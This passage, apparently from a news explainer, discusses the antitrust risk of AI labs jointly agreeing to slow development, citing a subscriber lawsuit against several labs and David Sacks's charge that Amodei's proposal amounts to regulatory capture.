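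Labs that agree to wait together take a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Laws that bound every lab would avoid that problem, but they could also protect the largest labs from new competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The largest labs have a commercial interest in rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, though Amodei's proposals would also delay Anthropic's own models.
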